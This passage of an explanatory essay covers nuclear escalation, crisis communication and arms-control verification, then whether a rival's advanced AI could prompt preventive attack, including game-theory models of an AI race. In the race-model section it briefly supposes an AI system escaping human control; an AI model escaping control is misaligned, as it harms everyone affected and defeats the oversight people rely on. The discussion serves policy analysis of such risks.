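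Officials struggled to decide how small a limited attack should be. The National Security Archive's *1974 U.S. War Game Launched 54 Nuclear Weapons in Iran* (2015) describes a war game in which the American side used 54 nuclear weapons in Iran to stop a Soviet invasion, and a January 1974 memo that treated this as a limited signal that might prevent a wider war. But Kissinger warned that a timid strike would probably lead the enemy to persevere, reply in kind, or both, as quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Too Mild a Nuclear Option*.

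A nuclear war can also stay limited only if the people directing it survive. A Pentagon study for Nixon concluded that American command centres could carry out a prepared attack but were too vulnerable to direct a limited nuclear war. The basic structure of the war plan changed little until the late 1970s, and even the later, more precise attacks would have killed very large numbers of civilians.

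### Limits that both sides can recognise

Schelling, who wrote about the fear of surprise attack, also explained why some limits are easier to keep than others. He asked a group of people where and when they would meet somebody in New York if the two could not talk beforehand. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. They could expect the other person to think of noon too, even though it was not an especially good time to meet.

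Enemies in a war face a similar problem, since they often cannot negotiate and do not believe each other when they can. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling points out that "no gas" is a rule both sides can arrive at separately. A rule that allowed gas only against soldiers, or only in defence, might be fairer, but the enemy might never guess it. Similarly, if a government privately decides to use only ten nuclear weapons, its enemy has no way of knowing after the tenth explosion that there will be no more.

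Limits kept in past wars, such as the one on gas in the Second World War, mostly fit this pattern. The limit on nuclear weapons has also become clearer over time. In the 1950s Secretary of State John Foster Dulles complained that people drew a false distinction between nuclear and other weapons. By 1964, according to Levine's summary of Schelling's lecture *An Astonishing Sixty Years* (2005), President Johnson was saying that there was no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon. In the lecture, Schelling wondered whether the long period without nuclear use was an achievement or just luck.

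This argument is a reason to doubt that a nuclear war could be kept small. Enemies might still find another limit, such as using nuclear weapons only at sea or only outside each other's homelands. But they would have to find it within hours, just after one of them had crossed the most obvious limit.

### Whether small options make war more likely

Critics of limited options fear that a president who has a small nuclear attack available will be more willing to use nuclear weapons. Suppose a president with only a massive plan would use it in 2% of serious conventional wars. With smaller options, the president might use nuclear weapons in 10% of such wars. If 30% of these uses led to an all-out exchange, the chance of one would rise from 2% to 3% per war. Limited options would reduce the danger only if fewer than one use in five escalated that far. Supporters can reply that a believable threat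 prevents some wars altogether. If it prevented half of them, the danger would fall to 1.5% for each war that would otherwise have happened. Nobody knows the real numbers, and no government has ever tested them.

The argument returned in August 2026, when Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, said a review of nuclear planning would look for limited options that made sense for limited stakes. He traced the idea to the Cold War and gave Schlesinger some of the credit, according to the Department of War's *Remarks by Under Secretary of War for Policy Elbridge Colby* (2026). These options probably mean more tactical nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026).

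The review may also give less weight to destroying an enemy's nuclear forces, the mission that most threatens a rival's ability to retaliate. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) notes that this could remove one reason for an arms race, but that the new options could make the United States rely more on threats to start a nuclear war. Supporters of a larger arsenal object that threats of small nuclear strikes are believable only if the United States would also win a large exchange. Daryl Kimball, who directs the association, warns that nobody can guarantee that even the smallest use will stay limited. The Insider's *NBC*, a Russian account of the review, quotes the analyst Maxim Starchak as saying that Moscow and Beijing see a risk of global nuclear war in the use of a nuclear weapon of any size.

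Some small options seem worth having as a reply to a small nuclear attack, because without them a president would face something like Schlesinger's choice. The case for using them first is much weaker, because an enemy that already expects the worst would have to notice a restraint that only the attacker knows about.

### Escalation that nobody intends

Limits can also fail without anyone deciding to break them. In *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991), the political scientist Barry Posen asked how a conventional war between NATO and the Soviet Union would have affected Soviet nuclear forces. NATO would have bombed air-defence radars to protect its pilots, but some of the same network helped the Soviet Union watch for a nuclear attack. To protect convoys, NATO navies would have hunted submarines in northern waters, where Soviet missile submarines also operated. Soviet leaders would have seen themselves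 losing both their warning system and their means of retaliation, much as they would have at the start of a nuclear first strike. Some of this was deliberate, since by 1986 the US Navy openly planned to attack missile submarines during a conventional war.

Ukraine's attacks on Russia have since tested part of the argument. Its drones hit a Russian early-warning radar in May 2024, and in June 2025 they destroyed about ten aircraft, most of them long-range bombers, by American estimates. Russia did not reply with nuclear weapons. This suggests that governments can absorb some damage to their nuclear forces without panicking. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia had no reason to think that the drones were clearing the way for a nuclear attack. If American missiles did the same damage to China during a war over Taiwan, Chinese leaders could not rule out a coming nuclear attack so easily.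 The crews of China's dual-use missiles would be in danger from the first day, and American commanders might want to destroy the communications that direct them.

Planners can reduce the risk by keeping a list of radars, bunkers and submarines not to attack. But pilots then have to fly past working radars, and a commander who is losing aircraft will want to shorten the list.

### Slow messages in the Cuban missile crisis

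In October 1962, American aircraft photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. President Kennedy announced a naval blockade and demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles, while his military prepared to bomb the sites and invade. The crisis ended on 28 October, when the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove them. Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and privately promised to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

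During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy and Khrushchev could barely talk to each other. On 26 October Khrushchev sent a long, emotional letter that offered a way out. The American embassy in Moscow had to translate, encode and transmit it in sections, and Washington didn't have the whole text for nearly twelve hours. By the time Kennedy's advisers had drafted a reply, Moscow radio was broadcasting a second letter with tougher terms, and the advisers wondered whether Khrushchev was still in charge. In Washington, the Soviet ambassador gave his cables to a telegraph company's bicycle messenger. Khrushchev broadcast his final acceptance by radio to save time.

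On 27 October American destroyers dropped small practice charges to make a Soviet submarine surface. Washington had told Moscow what this signal would mean, but the explanation never reached the crew, and the submarine carried a nuclear torpedo. One officer later recalled that the exhausted captain ordered his men to prepare the torpedo before others calmed him down. Some of the officer's colleagues doubted that the crew came so close to using it.

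In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link, and it began working that August. The hotline was a pair of teleprinters rather than a telephone because officials preferred written messages, which let each side write in its own language, translate carefully and think before answering. The main cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio link as backup.

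The hotline proved useful in the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces mistakenly attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, American carriers launched aircraft to help it. Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, why they were in the air. Two days later Kosygin used the hotline to threaten military action if Israel did not stop advancing in Syria, and Johnson moved warships closer to the coast. Leaders can use a fast message to clear up a misunderstanding or make a threat, and either may be better than leaving the other side to guess.

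A hotline would not have helped the submarine in 1962, because the delay was in communication between Moscow and its own crew. A hotline also fails if one side refuses to talk. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

### Rules for ships and exercises

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships shadowed each other closely, and crews pointed guns at one another or cut across each other's bows. In May 1967 an American destroyer collided with two Soviet ships in two days. The two navies negotiated the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which their governments signed in May 1972. Under it:

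- Ships had to follow the international rules for avoiding collisions and keep well clear of each other. Ships that were watching others had to avoid endangering or embarrassing them.
- Crews could not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at passing ships, or shine searchlights at a ship's bridge.
- Pilots had to approach ships and aircraft cautiously, and could not practise attacks on ships or perform aerobatics over them.
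- Each side had to give public warning, normally three to five days ahead, of anything it planned on the high seas that could endanger ships or aircraft.
- Naval officers had to meet every year to go through what had gone wrong.

The agreement did not limit the number of ships or where they could sail, and it set no minimum distance between them.

By the usual estimates, serious incidents fell from more than a hundred a year in the late 1960s to about forty in the early 1980s. The agreement probably deserves some of the credit, because better relations might explain a drop in the 1970s but not why the figure stayed low in the early 1980s, when relations were terrible. It did not stop deliberate acts. In February 1988, Soviet ships bumped two American warships in Black Sea waters that Moscow claimed.

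Large military exercises caused another fear, since an army practising an invasion looks much like one about to carry it out. In September 1986, 35 states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, agreed in Stockholm to announce their exercises in Europe. The rules covered the area from the Atlantic to the Urals and were stricter for larger exercises.

| Size of a land exercise | What the rules required |
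|---|---|
| At least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | Written notice to all the other states 42 days ahead |
| At least 17,000 troops | Observers from the other states as well |
| More than 40,000 troops | A place in the calendar that each state sent out by 15 November for the following year, and an outline a year before that |
| More than 75,000 troops | No exercise at all unless the state had sent out that early outline |

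A state that doubted another's honesty could demand an inspection, and the host could not refuse. The host had to admit the inspectors within 36 hours and let them stay for up to 48, but no state had to accept more than three inspections a year. In August 1987 American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk, which would have been hard to imagine a few years earlier.

The Stockholm rules made it harder to disguise a military buildup as an exercise, but they would not have covered the NATO exercise that alarmed Soviet forces in 1983, which involved few troops. Governments could also work around such rules. Later, stricter rules required countries to invite observers to exercises of 13,000 troops or more, and in 2017 Russia and Belarus declared one of 12,700. Western governments thought the real number was several times larger. In February 2022 Ukraine used the same rules to ask Russia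 to explain its troops on the Ukrainian border, and Russia did not answer. The rules could not prevent the invasion that followed, but a government with an innocent explanation would have had good reason to give it.

### Counting weapons without trust

Two hostile governments can agree to limit their weapons if each can see for itself whether the other is cheating. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of their missile launchers, partly because satellites could count silos and submarines without the other side's permission. But the agreement did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, which satellites could not see, and both sides went on adding more.

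To count warheads, the two sides needed people on the ground. New START, which Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each. Twice a year each side gave the other detailed figures, and it also reported when it moved or scrapped a missile. Each could make up to 18 inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. When inspectors came to a missile base, the procedure went roughly like this:

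1. The hosts stated how many warheads each missile carried.
2. The inspectors chose one missile.
3. The hosts opened its nose and covered the warheads, so that the inspectors could not learn their design.
4. The inspectors counted the shapes under the covers.

Inspectors can check one missile per visit and still be likely to find a dangerous violation before it matters, even if they miss smaller ones. Suppose a country has 400 missiles and secretly puts extra warheads on 40 of them. If inspectors choose one missile at random on each of ten visits a year, they have a 65% chance of catching at least one false count within a year, and a 96% chance within three. If the country cheats on only four missiles, the chance after three years is about 26%, but four missiles would hardly change the balance between two countries with hundreds each.

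Two large arsenals are easier to inspect than a small one, because if a country has few missiles and relies on hiding them, revealing their location could help an enemy destroy them. China has long objected to such openness. Inspectors can report a violation but can't force a country to comply. The United States concluded that Russia had tested a missile forbidden by an earlier treaty, failed to persuade it to comply, and left that treaty in 2019.

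### The end of New START

Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023, during the war in Ukraine, and stopped sending data, though both governments said they would keep to the limits. They seem to have mostly done so. Truthdig's *Last Treaty Curbing US, Russian Nuclear Weapons Has Collapsed* cites a State Department report that Russia may have briefly exceeded the warhead limit by a small amount.

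New START expired on 5 February 2026. The previous September, President Putin had offered to keep its main limits for another year. Trump called this a good idea, but *Four options for arms control after New START* (Woolf, 2026) found no sign that the two sides discussed it further. Putin did not offer to resume the exchange of data, so the United States would have had to rely on its satellites and spies. As the treaty ended, Trump called it a bad deal. *No limits, no inspections* (Fox News, 2026) reports that Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's arms control chief, said a treaty with only one nuclear power no longer made sense while China was building nuclear weapons without limits. Russia replied that Britain and France should then be included too.

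In February the United States and Russia reportedly agreed informally to do nothing drastic for six months while they talked (Lewis and Stein, *(Just Like) New START is Over*, 2026). Six months later, the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) that they were not talking, though it found no sign that the United States had exceeded the old New START limits. Congress has funded work to reopen missile tubes on submarines and told the Pentagon to study putting more warheads on its land-based missiles. No arms race between the two countries has visibly started, but each now has less information to judge whether one has.

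American experts disagree about whether the United States needs a larger nuclear force. Supporters argue that it may have to deter Russia and China at the same time, which New START's limits did not account for. Opponents expect both rivals to respond by building more. In *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn’t*, Albertson (2026) suggests a treaty with Russia based on inspections and information instead of numerical limits. This might suit governments that want to stay free to expand their forces, and each would at least know what the other was building.

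### The meeting in Shenzhen

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen, the first three-way meeting of their countries' leaders. They agreed to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, and declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Their statement gave no timetable and, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), set out no steps towards limiting arsenals or managing risks.

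Xi proposed regular meetings and a three-way crisis channel, as Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control*. China has usually refused to discuss limits until the United States and Russia make deep cuts. Xi's published remarks in Shenzhen did not repeat that condition, which may be a small opening. But Trump told Fox News the same morning that China had asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons in return for a halt, which he said would be hard for him to do. China and the United States last held formal nuclear arms control talks in November 2023, and China then refused to continue them because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

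### Whether agreements improve relations

Governments have made the declaration about nuclear war before, and what followed has varied. Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev first agreed on the words in 1985. Treaties in 1987 and 1991 then abolished a whole class of missiles and cut long-range weapons, and Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* credits the declaration with helping to prepare the ground. Russia, the United States, China, Britain and France made the same declaration in January 2022, and Russia invaded Ukraine the following month. In the 1980s, Gorbachev had not only made the declaration but also let foreign inspectors into Soviet bases and withdrawn an army from Afghanistan.

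A sceptic can go further and argue that rivals sign agreements when relations are already improving and drop them when they are not. Recent relations between the United States and China give this some support. The two countries agreed on rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft in 2014 and 2015, yet the Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese interceptions of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023. Such interceptions became rarer around the time President Biden met Xi that November. The rules had not changed, but China's leaders seem to have become more willing to follow them.

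But enemies have also kept agreements when relations were very bad. The US Senate never approved the arms treaty of 1979, partly because the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, yet both sides largely observed its limits for years (Коммерсантъ, *Правила Судного дня*, 2026). The two governments set up the hotline in response to the worst crisis of the Cold War, and they remained enemies afterward. Both feared an accidental war, so the hotline made sense for each of them even if the other was hostile. Limits on numbers need more than this shared fear, because a government that keeps them gives up weapons it might want.

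A first agreement after Shenzhen would therefore have the best chance if it required little of each side and could survive a quarrel. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to warn each other at least 24 hours before testing a long-range missile, and in 2023 Russia said it would keep giving these warnings. Russia and China have a similar arrangement. In 2024 China also warned Washington before firing a missile into the Pacific, though no standing agreement required it to. A three-way promise of such warnings would limit no weapons and need no inspectors, and it would make radar crews in all three countries less likely to mistake a test for an attack.

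## Could a rival's advanced AI look like a threat to survival?

On the day of the three-way meeting in Shenzhen, Trump also told a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States led the world in "superintelligence", the word his government has preferred for AI since September. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that he called it "almost completely good" and rejected "any form of globalist regulation". Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Xi called for cooperation on safety.

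Neither president said that the other's AI threatened his country's survival. Some researchers think a government could come to believe this as the technology improves, and might then attack. Their argument has four premises:

1. Leaders believe that advanced AI could give a state a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on all others, including those with nuclear weapons.
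2. They fear that a rival would use this advantage against their survival.
3. They can see the shift in power coming while there is still time to act.
4. They think that force or sabotage could stop it at a bearable cost.

A government that accepts all four faces an extreme form of the commitment problem, because its rival cannot make a binding promise not to use its future strength. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes a similar argument by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. They expect great powers to stop each other's AI projects with cyberattacks on data centres or even strikes on the centres' power supply.

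### Whether AI could defeat nuclear deterrence

James Fearon, who described the commitment problem in 1995, thinks AI is very unlikely to undo nuclear deterrence. In his chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that to overcome deterrence, a state would need either a first strike that destroyed all of its rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence. He means his argument to cover both artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks, and superintelligence.

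A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at almost the same moment. Suppose it requires 1,000 independent steps, each with a 99.9% chance of success. The whole strike would succeed only about 37% of the time. Raising each step's chance to 99.99% would raise the total to about 90%, still leaving the attacker with about a one in ten chance of losing cities. The attacker could not confirm these odds beforehand, because nobody can rehearse such an attack. The defender can also add decoys or choose routes by coin toss, which a computer could not predict from the information it has.

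A cyberattack on the systems that carry launch orders might partly disarm a rival, but Fearon expects the damage to be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. Defenders can disconnect the most important computers from outside networks and keep tables of codes on paper.

Missile defence has a similar problem, because warheads can change course unpredictably or arrive by other means. Fearon suggests that a desperate state could hide small nuclear bombs in an enemy's country, just as smugglers get huge volumes of drugs past governments that try hard to stop them. He has no answer only if AI can control the minds of generals and presidents, and he thinks nuclear weapons might not be among the five biggest problems in such a world.

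Fearon compares war between great powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually won. A crisis between nuclear states is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so it matters a lot which side cares more. North Korea has a tiny economy, but the United States cannot safely invade it. By this reasoning, if a state used superior AI to threaten China's existence, China's government would accept more risk of nuclear war than its rival would, because it would have everything to lose.

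This argument gives states good reason not to fear conquest, but it is weaker against other dangers. Nuclear weapons do little to stop foreign propaganda from turning a population against its rulers, and a threat to destroy cities in response would be hard to believe. Fearon doubts that AI could persuade huge majorities to share one opinion and expects more distrust and division instead, which may not reassure rulers who fear losing office. He also accepts that AI could make a first strike somewhat more likely to succeed until the defender adapts, which would make both sides more nervous in a crisis.

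Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, also find it far from clear that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, but they worry mainly that foreign governments may fear one anyway. Karl Mueller of RAND similarly argues, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, that leaders' beliefs about the technology matter more for peace than what it can do.

### What American and Chinese leaders said in 2026

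American politicians have described AI as a contest that the United States must not lose. In September, Trump called warnings of an AI catastrophe a "sick conspiracy" that pleased only China, and added, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" House Speaker Mike Johnson said that hasty regulation would lose the race to China and that this was "a threat to every single American". Senator Ted Cruz said that if there were going to be killer robots, he would rather they were American than Chinese. CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* reports all three statements.

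Xi has spoken more about control. In June he warned of a "loss of control" of AI, and at the White House on 24 September he said that both countries had a responsibility to keep it under human control. Before that meeting, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?* Xi also mentioned the Thucydides trap, the idea that an established power and a rising one tend to go to war. Business Today's *Trump Xi meet* reports that he thought dialogue and crisis management could avoid it. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed to set up a channel on AI safety. They also agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

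China's leaders see AI as a "power maximiser" and think China should be the leading force in it, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies says in MyJoyOnline's *AI superpower ambitions take centre stage as Trump and Xi meet*. Beijing has rejected calls to slow down, which it regards as an American attempt to stay dominant. But another analyst in the article says China cares more about spreading AI through its economy than about building the best model.

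These statements show that both governments expect AI to bring power, but not that either expects it to cancel nuclear deterrence. No leader quoted here threatened to attack the other country's AI projects. Johnson came closest to calling a Chinese lead an existential threat, though he was arguing against a domestic law at the time. Public statements are also poor evidence of what governments fear, because a government planning sabotage would be very unlikely to announce it, and one that wanted money for its AI industry would have reason to exaggerate the danger from abroad.

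### Whether a rival would use the advantage

Patell and Guest call it "trampling" when a country uses a decisive strategic advantage to undermine another country's survival. They write about fears in China and other countries that the United States might do this, but Americans could fear the same of China.

A frightened government may doubt three things: that such an advantage is possible, that its rival is on course to get one, and that the rival would use it for trampling. It might put the chance of the first at 50%, the second at 50% if the first is true, and the third at 40% if both are true. The chance of being trampled would then be 10%. If the rival persuades the government that the third is only 10% likely, the chance of being trampled falls to 2.5%, which may be too low to justify a war. If the government also expects to catch up later, it only needs the rival to hold back for a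 few years.

Reassuring rivals is harder in an AI race than in an ordinary arms race. Countries behave well today partly because others can punish them, and a decisive advantage in AI would remove that restraint. A promise backed by a large sum of money may mean little if AI makes the country many times richer. Leaders also change, and a government with honest intentions may be tempted to dominate others once it can do so easily. Patell and Guest call these the power shift problem and the type shift problem.

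Foreign governments may not distinguish between American companies and the American state. When AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the best human players at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated its victories as a sign of American national power. A company's promise to use its AI peacefully might therefore not reassure officials in Beijing unless the American government backed it.

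### Whether a government could see it coming

Governments find AI much harder to measure than missiles. Researchers at Stanford put the best American model only 2.7% ahead of its Chinese rivals in test scores in March 2026, but a different measure can put a different country in front. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that tests of AI are imprecise and often wrong, and that a secret cyberattack could weaken an army without its commanders knowing. Two governments might then go to war, each expecting to win.

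Satellites can photograph a large data centre, but they can't show what its computers are doing. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points out that AI development takes place inside commercial clouds, networks of rented computers that companies use for all kinds of work. Photographs also can't reveal a better algorithm, which can get much more out of the same chips. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack.

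When a government cannot tell how far ahead its rival is, it will wait if it is cautious, but if it assumes the worst, it may decide that the rival is hiding a breakthrough. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps therefore sees the long period of uncertainty before advanced AI arrives as the main danger, and thinks a faster and more open race could be safer. In the same volume, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage replies that speed makes companies and countries cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument also depends heavily on the race being open, and governments that expect a large military advantage have good reason to keep their work secret.

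How much warning a government gets also depends on how quickly new AI changes the balance of power. Fearon thinks even brilliant weapon designs would have to wait for factories, training and many small decisions by people who disagree. Rendall and colleagues take more seriously the possibility of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems design better AI systems in faster and faster cycles. A government might then learn of the danger only when it was too late to act, so faster change makes a well-timed attack less likely. But a government that expects such speed may be tempted to attack early, on weaker evidence.

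### Whether force could stop it

According to *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A missile attack on even a few data centres would be an act of war against a nuclear state. If a state expects nuclear retaliation to destroy it even after a successful strike, attacking makes no sense, however much it fears the rival's AI.

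Sabotage is a more realistic danger. Mueller's list of possible targets includes labs, chip factories, data centres, power lines, AI models and the people who build them. The methods range from missiles to hacking and assassination. Some cost almost nothing, so a government may try them even with a small chance of success. It may also hope that nobody can prove who was responsible.

But a hidden act of sabotage would probably delay a rival's programme by months, and the victim could then protect its projects better. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that physical security around such projects may increase quickly as the stakes rise. To stop a large programme for good, an attacker would have to strike repeatedly, and each attack would make its involvement harder to hide.

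China may not want to stop American AI projects. Mueller suggests that it could let American companies do the expensive work, steal or copy the results, and then try to put them to better use. Destroying the labs it was spying on would undermine that plan. This gives China a reason for patience that it never had with American nuclear missiles, but that reason would disappear if Chinese leaders expected the first state to develop advanced AI to stay ahead permanently.

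### When a preventive attack is most likely

The most detailed study of this question is by Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They identify four things that shape a leader's decision:

- The expected shift in power, including how large and how fast it is and how long it will last.
- How well the available kinds of attack would work.
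- What those attacks would cost.
- Whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable, either as a war or as extreme demands once the rival is stronger.

They find an attack most likely if leaders believe that advanced AI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages. The danger is greater still if leaders also expect these changes to come quickly and believe that the first state to develop such AI will keep its lead. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the study as saying that such leaders "might roll the iron dice" if they also thought they could avoid a general war. Slower change would give a lagging state time to catch up and less reason to attack.

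Burdette and Demelash examined three scenarios and concluded that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on advanced AI than to prevent a rival's. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion. The usual account, in which a lagging state attacks out of fear, may therefore leave out the more dangerous case. A plausible reason for the difference is that a state that already has the technology knows what it can do and may have better means of attack, while a lagging state is weaker and has to guess.

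There is a little evidence that beliefs of this kind change what officials recommend. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that in RAND exercises about the arrival of AGI, participants who thought it would give the first mover a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the American government's normal procedures. Because participants faced no real danger, the exercises may overstate how far they would go.

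Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, sees the study by Burdette and Demelash as implying that people who warn governments about how powerful AI could become may make an attack more likely, because they teach leaders to see AI as decisive. But leaders who know nothing about the technology could also panic when it arrives. It seems better to tell them about both AI's potential power and the obstacles that Fearon describes.

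### A race in which disaster deters nobody

Besides a rival's attack, both sides have to fear that an AI system will escape human control. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the finance scholar Tan (2026) built a model in which even a large shared danger does not make both governments slow down.

Two states are close to being able to deploy advanced AI. One that works as intended is worth *V*, and the project costs *I*. The chance that it works safely is π. If it does not, both states suffer a disaster that costs each of them *D*. The state that deploys second gets a share *S* of the prize. The payoffs to the leader (*L*) and the follower (*F*) are:

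- *L* = (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- *F* = *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The expected cost of disaster, (1 − π)*D*, appears in both lines. When a state asks whether leading is better than following, it therefore cancels out. The state will try to deploy first once *V* exceeds:

- *V*ₚ = *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)π)

But deploying is worth more than nothing only if *V* exceeds a different threshold:

- *V*ₛ = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / ((1 − *S*)π)

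Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", where both states rush to deploy AI even though each expects to lose by doing so.

For a nuclear first strike, Tan lets π stand for the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons and assumes that a state that waits keeps the peace, which is worth 0. The prize needed to justify an attack is then:

- *V* = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π

This rises with *D*, so a more terrible war is a stronger deterrent. The table shows the results if *I* is 10, π is 80% and the loser of the AI race gets nothing.

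| Cost of disaster to each state | Prize needed to race to deploy AI | Prize needed for deployment to be worthwhile, or for a nuclear first strike |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 100 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 1,000 | 12.5 | 262.5 |

Suppose the prize is worth 25 and the disaster is a loss of 100. A state that deploys first has an expected payoff of 20 − 20 − 10 = −10, while a state that comes second has an expected payoff of −20. Each state would therefore rather deploy first, although both would be better off if neither deployed.

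This result assumes that the rival is certain to deploy anyway, with the same risk of disaster, so a state that waits avoids nothing. If waiting has some chance of preventing a disaster, the size of the loss matters again. Suppose a disaster would mean a loss of 1,000, and there is only a 90% chance that the rival deploys while this state waits, with nothing happening otherwise. The prize needed to justify deployment then rises from 12.5 to 37.5. If the chance is 50%, it rises to 137.5.

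Tan defends the assumption by describing a race already under way, in which the rival accelerates by default. He contrasts this with an earlier RAND model, by Lisa Abraham and colleagues, of the moment before a race begins. In that model, mutual restraint is stable if the danger from unsafe AI outweighs the advantage of being first. Tan's model also assumes that more research time makes AI safer, but it compares leading and following at a single moment, so it leaves out the safety that a delay would add. His model is a good description of two governments that have already given up on influencing each other, but it can't show that they should give up.

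In the model, a state has an even stronger reason to lead if it thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's. With no prize for second place, the advantage of leading becomes π₁*V* − *I* + *D*(π₁ − π₂), where π₁ is the state's estimate of its own safety and π₂ its estimate of the rival's. If these are 80% and 70%, and *D*, the loss from disaster, is 1,000, the last term is 100. The state would then rather deploy an AI of no value than let the rival deploy its own. A state might be right that its AI is safer, but both sides can believe this about their own, and then a greater fear of disaster makes both go faster.

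A larger share for the loser reduces the pressure to race. In the example where a disaster causes a loss of 100, a 40% share raises the prize needed to make racing worthwhile from 12.5 to 62.5. Deployment also starts to benefit the two states combined at 62.5.

### A race in which both sides prefer to stop

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a more hopeful result with a different model. Each of two states either races, with a 15% risk of disaster if it wins, or pauses to make its system completely safe. A state that races is more likely to win against one that pauses. Winning safely is worth 1, and the loser of a safe race gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the size of the winner's advantage. A loss of control costs each state *C*, which may be greater than 1. For state *i* facing state *j*, the expected payoff is:

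- P(*i* wins) × [*s*ᵢ − (1 − *s*ᵢ)*C*] + P(*j* wins) × [*s*ⱼ(1 − *W*) − (1 − *s*ⱼ)*C*]

Here *s* is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races. The table shows how large *C* has to be before a state prefers to pause, if the two states are equally capable.

| Situation | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, little technical uncertainty | 1.6 | 8.9 |
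| Winner takes all, more technical uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser gets 0.3, little technical uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the situation in the top row, both states race if *C* is below 1.6. If it is above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. Between those figures, each will pause if it trusts the other to pause, as in Rousseau's stag hunt. Roussel and colleagues think governments may be moving towards a pause because experts, voters and officials have taken the risk more seriously since 2023.

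The two models differ mainly in what a pause can achieve. In Tan's model, the rival deploys regardless, and the danger is the same whoever goes first. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state that pauses has some chance of winning with a safe system, even against a rival that races, so a pause always prevents some disasters. This assumption is generous, since a country that stops work might not win anything. If both states pause, one of them still gets the full prize with no risk, which makes a moratorium look more attractive than a simple ban would. The model also has only one round, so the states cannot watch for cheating and respond.

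Leaders' beliefs about *C* may matter more than these details. Trump has called the danger of catastrophe a hoax, which in this model would push the United States towards racing even if its experts disagreed with him. Xi's warnings about loss of control would favour restraint, but China, too, has rejected a slowdown. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that shared existential risks could create conditions for cooperation. None of these models can predict whether governments will judge the risk to be large enough.

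### The case for keeping a lead

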